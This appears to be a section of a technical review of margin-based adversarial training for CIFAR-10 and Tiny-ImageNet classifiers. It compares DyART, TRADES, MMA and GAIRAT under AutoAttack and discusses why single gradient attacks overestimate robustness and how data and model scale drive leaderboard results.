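Without a certificate, a robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. The component study by Brooks and colleagues shows how much the choice of attack can matter. They trained a VGG-16, a small network of an older design, on CIFAR-10 with a simplified version of Elsayed and colleagues' hinge loss, then added parts of DyART to see which helped.

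Each network was tested against two attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255: APGD-CE, the self-tuning PGD attack with cross-entropy, and the full AutoAttack. For each method, Brooks and colleagues searched over training settings and kept two networks, one chosen for accuracy on unaltered images and one for accuracy under APGD-CE. The table gives accuracies in percent for the second network for each method, except in its first and last rows.

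| Training | λ | No attack | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | – | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 25 | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| Hinge, burn-in | 25 | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| Exponential, burn-in | 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| Exponential, burn-in | 1000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| DyART | 1000 | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |
| DyART, chosen for ordinary accuracy | 1000 | 84.89 | 18.77 | 0.01 |

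The network trained with the exponential penalty and λ = 1000 correctly classifies only 0.13% of test images under AutoAttack's four attacks combined. Under one of them, APGD-CE, its accuracy is 49.26%, the highest by almost 16 points. This lead is not a gain in robustness, because the other attacks find adversarial examples within the same budget for nearly all the images on which APGD-CE fails.

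### Which components helped?

Brooks and colleagues conclude that a burn-in and a heavier penalty on small margins both help, that a more accurate distance does not necessarily help, and that an accurate gradient of the margin helps a great deal. The conclusions about the burn-in and the penalty rest on results under APGD-CE. The burn-in nearly doubled accuracy under that attack for the networks chosen for robustness, but raised it only from 13.17% to 13.30% for those chosen for ordinary accuracy. All of these networks have 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

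The evidence for the exponential shape is weaker still. With λ at 25 for both, the exponential did slightly worse than the hinge with burn-in. Its large gain came when λ rose to 1000, and there is no hinge run at 1000 to compare it with. The search for the hinge's λ tried 10, 15, 20 and 25, and the largest worked best, so a higher value might have done better.

Brooks and colleagues raised λ because the exponential changes the scale of the loss. But at α = 3 the exponential's slope is close to the hinge's, so the higher λ made the margin term 33 to 40 times stronger than in the hinge runs.

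The third conclusion comes from replacing the straight-line estimate with distances from the FAB attack, which lowered accuracy under APGD-CE from 14.29% to 5.40%. Brooks and colleagues don't explain how they differentiated those distances. If training held FAB's boundary point fixed, the margin term had no gradient with respect to the weights, and the run can't show whether accurate distances help.

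The fourth conclusion is the most plausible, since only DyART keeps substantial accuracy under AutoAttack. But no run changes only the gradient. DyART also differs from the FAB runs in its penalty, λ, burn-in and treatment of misclassified images.

The last row of the table also counts against this conclusion. That network came from the same DyART search, which varied learning rates and batch sizes, and it used the same margin gradient, yet AutoAttack breaks it almost completely. An accurate gradient is clearly not enough for robustness in this setting, though it may be necessary.

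The study includes no network trained with ordinary PGD, so we can't tell whether 33.24% is good for a VGG-16. DyART's ordinary accuracy is 16 points below that of the network trained only with cross-entropy, which is a large drop.

### How a network passes one attack and fails another

A gradient attack needs a loss whose slope points towards an adversarial example. Cross-entropy can fail to provide one when the network is very confident (see the first section). With two classes and single-precision arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit margin exceeds about 17, which makes the gradient with respect to that class's logit zero.

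Unbalanced logits cause a different failure, in which the gradient is large enough but points towards the wrong class. Take the second three-class example from the section on smoothing and multiply its logits by 5:

$$z_A = 10, \qquad z_B = 5 + 2.5x_1 - 0.5x_2, \qquad z_C = 20x_2.$$

The multiplication does not move any decision boundary. The nearest boundary to the image at (0, 0) is still the one with C, at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5. But cross-entropy now gives B's gradient about 148 times the weight of C's, so a PGD step from the image raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$. With a budget of 1, the attack ends in the corner (1, −1), where the logits are 10, 8 and −20, and stays there.

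The attack fails even though a perturbation half the size of the budget would reach the decision boundary. The same attack succeeds when it uses the original logits.

A loss that is nearly flat around the image can also mislead an attack, as happened in MMA training before Ding and colleagues added a cross-entropy term on the unaltered images.

AutoAttack's other three attacks guard against these failures in different ways. One is a second self-tuning PGD attack, for which Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, the ratio is

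$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{k\ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. If the true class has a logit of 30 and the next two have 10 and 5, the ratio is −0.8. If we divide all three by 10, it is still −0.8, while the cross-entropy rises from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.20.

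An attack using the basic ratio would still follow B in the three-class example, because B is the runner-up. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, with a slightly different denominator, that aims at one rival class at a time. When the target is C, the attack raises $x_2$ from the first step. FAB also targets individual classes, and large logits don't weaken it.

Square doesn't use gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps a change if it brings the image closer to misclassification. A flat or misleading gradient can't stop it, although it needs many more attempts when the input has thousands of values. In the three-class example, two of the four corners of the allowed region, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), are adversarial, so even random guessing would soon find one.

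Large logits may explain why one network keeps 49.26% accuracy under APGD-CE. Its loss uses the straight-line estimate with a frozen denominator, which rewards larger logits, and a λ of 1000 makes that reward very strong. Dividing the trained network's logits by a constant and running APGD-CE again would test this explanation. If accuracy collapsed, saturated cross-entropy would be the cause of the original result. Brooks and colleagues don't report this test or say which of AutoAttack's attacks broke the network.

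AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples, but it seems to miss few on ordinary adversarially trained networks. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, with entries up to November 2020, marks five CIFAR-10 defences whose developers had found a lower robust accuracy with their own attacks than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was 0.06 percentage points. AutoAttack's figure is less reliable for defences with unusual components, which need attacks designed for them.

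### Published margin losses under AutoAttack

The same leaderboard includes networks trained with several margin-based losses. Ding and colleagues measured 47.18% accuracy at 8/255 for MMA training with a target of 32/255, using PGD and perturbations transferred from other networks. RobustBench lists an MMA network that has the same ordinary accuracy, 84.36%, and 41.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. If it is the same network, the original attacks failed to find adversarial examples for nearly 6% of the test images.

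The Max-Mahalanobis center loss replaces cross-entropy with the squared distance between an image's features and a preset centre for its class. The centres lie as far apart as possible, so the loss separates the classes in the network's last layer instead of in the input space. On RobustBench, it has 43.48% robust accuracy and 80.89% ordinary accuracy. *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon and colleagues, 2019) pushes points on the decision boundary away from the data without finding the closest ones, and has 40.22% robust accuracy.

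None of the three reaches the 44.04% accuracy under attack of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with plain PGD. That network is larger, which may explain part of the difference. But the level-set method also reaches only 40.22% on a ResNet-18, while *Fast is better than free* reaches 43.21% on a ResNet-18 by training with a one-step attack that takes little compute. Four published defences at the bottom of the list have less than 2%.

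GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images that PGD fools in few steps, was proposed as an improvement on standard adversarial training. But when Xu and colleagues trained the same architecture with each method, the GAIRAT network had 38.16% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.20% for the network trained the standard way.

The weighting may be responsible, because training can stop defending an image once ten-step PGD fails on it, even if a stronger attack would succeed.

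GAIRAT also has a much higher published score of 59.64%, listed in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website that reproduces a later RobustBench table. But that network used additional training data. In the same table, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier method with extra data and the same architecture, has 59.53%. GAIRAT's weighting therefore adds little or nothing beyond the effect of the extra data.

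### Comparing methods on one network

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of margin losses with competing methods. All their CIFAR-10 networks are WRN-28-10s with the Swish activation and averaged weights, and they evaluate each one with AutoAttack. In the table, AWP is the method from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, and MAIL-TRADES applies MAIL's weights to the TRADES loss. Accuracies are in percent, and the figures after ± are the reported spread.

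| Method | No attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyART | 85.55 | 54.69 ± 0.14 | 35.74 | 20.79 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 54.28 ± 0.19 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| AWP | 84.27 | 53.92 ± 0.17 | 35.24 | 20.40 |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.65 | 53.20 ± 0.16 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| MART | 83.37 | 52.91 ± 0.24 | 35.16 | 18.80 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96 | 50.14 ± 0.29 | 31.57 | 16.98 |
| MMA training | 83.22 | 44.02 ± 0.33 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
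| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 38.16 ± 0.32 | 19.01 | 7.55 |

DyART and MMA training both increase distances to the boundary, but they are more than ten points apart at 8/255, and MMA training is nine points behind standard adversarial training. Increasing the margin evidently doesn't guarantee a good result. The two methods differ in how they search for the boundary and how they weight each image, among other things, and this table doesn't show which differences explain the gap.

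At 8/255, DyART leads TRADES by 0.41 points, or 41 test images in 10,000. If the spreads are standard deviations between training runs, the difference between two single runs would vary by about 0.24 points. The lead would then be 1.7 times that variation, which suggests a real advantage but doesn't establish one. DyART's lead over standard adversarial training is more reliable, because at 1.49 points it would be about seven times the corresponding variation.

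DyART's 2.6-point advantage over TRADES in ordinary accuracy is more convincing than its advantage under attack. TRADES is ahead by 0.91 points at 12/255 and 0.80 points at 16/255, so neither method is better at every budget in this table.

Uneven tuning also makes the ranking less certain. Xu and colleagues report twelve DyART settings on this network, with accuracies from 53.50% to 54.82% at 8/255. That spread is three times DyART's lead over TRADES, and only six of the twelve settings beat TRADES, which has only one reported setting. The DyART setting in the table is not the best of the twelve at 8/255, so Xu and colleagues did not just pick the highest test score. Still, TRADES might also have gained a few tenths of a point if twelve settings had been tried.

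DyART looks better under one of the other settings than under the published one. With α = 5, a target of 20/255 and λ = 1000, it has 83.94% ordinary accuracy, 54.39% at 8/255, 37.59% at 12/255 and 23.61% at 16/255. It beats TRADES at every budget Xu and colleagues tested, by only about 0.1 points at budgets up to 8/255 but by two points at 16/255. Because we chose this setting after seeing the results, and nobody retuned TRADES for larger budgets, a fresh comparison would have to confirm the advantage.

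The normalisation layer matters more than the choice between DyART and TRADES. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other images in the batch, and trained for half as many epochs. Robust accuracy at 8/255 fell to 50.03% for DyART, 49.29% for TRADES and 46.27% for standard adversarial training. Each drop was at least 4.6 points, more than ten times the original gap between DyART and TRADES. DyART still led, so its original lead is less likely to have come from one lucky configuration.

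On Tiny-ImageNet, with a ResNet-18, DyART leads at every budget:

| Method | No attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyART | 49.71 | 18.02 ± 0.18 | 10.08 | 5.65 |
| MART | 45.51 | 17.79 ± 0.15 | 9.91 | 5.31 |
| TRADES | 46.68 | 16.76 ± 0.17 | 8.97 | 4.43 |
| Standard adversarial training | 48.09 | 16.46 ± 0.19 | 7.74 | 3.05 |

Under attack at 8/255, DyART and MART differ by only 0.23 points, no more than we would expect between runs. Five of the twelve DyART settings on this dataset beat MART at that attack strength. But DyART's accuracy on unaltered images is 4.2 points higher, which is far outside the variation between runs. The best-supported advantage of DyART on both datasets is therefore that it matches the strongest competitor's robustness with higher accuracy on unaltered images.

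### What extra data adds to DyART

All of these networks learned only from the original training images. Xu and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 with DyART on 10 million additional CIFAR-10-style images generated by a diffusion model. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 54.69% to 63.89%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 85.55% to 93.69%. They did not tune the settings for the larger dataset, so these may not be DyART's best results.

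Extra data helped less as the attack budget grew, adding 11.0 points at 4/255, 9.2 at 8/255, 6.6 at 12/255 and 2.1 at 16/255. The target margin remained 16/255, so training stopped enlarging margins at the budget where the gain became small. A higher target might have moved some of the benefit to larger budgets, but higher targets usually lower ordinary accuracy.

Xu and colleagues do not report results for a TRADES network trained on the same 10 million images. Their experiment therefore shows that DyART benefits from more data, but not whether it benefits more than other losses do.

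### The current leaders and their losses

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that in July 2026 RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, had 98 networks published from 2018 to 2024. Their average robust accuracy was 53.44%, so DyART without extra data is close to average. The top network had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% ordinary accuracy.

That record comes from two pieces of work, neither of which introduced a margin loss. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a large WideResNet to 74% robust accuracy. They trained it on 300 million different generated images, using the TRADES loss (2019), ten-step PGD, averaged weights and the smooth SiLU activation.

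In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) then modified the leading network after training by inserting an operation before each activation function. The operation replaces values close to their channel's average with that average and leaves other values unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the class but give an attacker something to exploit.

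This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. It also raised the best ImageNet result, at a budget of 4/255, from 59.56% to 62.12%. The operation has zero slope around each average, so Amini and colleagues add it after training. The same flat region can hide useful directions from a gradient attack, so AutoAttack may overestimate the modified network's robustness more than the original's, which would inflate the gain. AutoAttack partly guards against this by including Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients.

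### How much comes from data and model size?

The TRADES network that Xu and colleagues trained has 54.28% robust accuracy, almost 20 points less than the one by Bartoldson and colleagues. Both use the same basic loss, so most of the difference must come from the data, the size of the network and the amount of training, although smaller details of the recipes also differ. The choice between TRADES and DyART changed robust accuracy by 0.41 points.

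RobustBench's early entries help to separate the effect of extra data from that of network size. Two networks with the same 70-layer architecture had 57.14% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.87% with it, a difference of 8.7 points. Among networks with extra data, the 28-layer WRN-28-10 had 62.76% and the 70-layer architecture had 65.87%, a difference of 3.1 points. DyART's gain of 9.2 points on a fixed architecture also suggests that data contributes more than size at this scale.

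Bartoldson and colleagues measured both effects systematically. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images. For data of a given quality, they modelled the test loss as

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, while $E$ remains however large both become. Better images lower both $B$ and $E$.

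The formula shows why enlarging only the network or only the dataset eventually stops helping. With one of the best image generators, the most efficient network size grew as computation to the power 0.56, and the most efficient dataset size as computation to the power 0.43. With ten times as much computation, the most efficient choice would therefore be a network 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. When the images are poor, a larger share of the computation should go to the network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also notes that low-quality data limits the gains from scaling.

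Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate the fit and predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. A forecast over such a range is uncertain, but reaching 90% through scale alone looks impractical.

They also showed people a small sample of the attacked images that fooled their best network. From the answers, they estimate that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer match their original labels to a human. The test still counts those labels as correct, so part of the remaining measured error is an artefact of the test.

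This matters especially for margin losses, because their targets are often two to four times the 8/255 budget. If some images already lose their class within 8/255, a target of 16/255 or 32/255 will train the network to keep the original label on more perturbed images that no longer belong to that class, and changing the penalty function cannot fix this.

Extra data has also reduced the drop in ordinary accuracy from adversarial training. Bunzel lists 96.0% accuracy for a WRN-28-10 without adversarial training. DyART scores about 10.4 points lower when trained without generated images and 2.3 points lower with them. Across the 96 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel could match to a similar architecture, the average drop was 7.6 points.

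### Margin losses at current scale

There is little recent evidence on distance-based margin losses. The 2025 study by Brooks and colleagues used a small network and no extra data, which is far from current practice. Certified training has reached a larger scale, with LipNeXt using the margin-based EMMA loss in 2026 on networks with up to two billion parameters. There appear to be no published tests of losses such as DyART and MMA training on vision-language models, which classify images by comparing them with text.

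An obvious experiment would be to replace TRADES with DyART in the recipe of Bartoldson and colleagues, keeping the network and images the same, but the comparison should also account for computation. On the hardware that Xu and colleagues used, a TRADES training step took 573 ms and a DyART step with its usual 20 search iterations took 1,171 ms. A TRADES run could therefore use about twice its usual computation and still match one DyART run. Under the scaling results, that doubling would go toward a network 1.5 times as large and 1.3 times as many images. DyART would be the better use of the same computation only if it beat that larger TRADES network.
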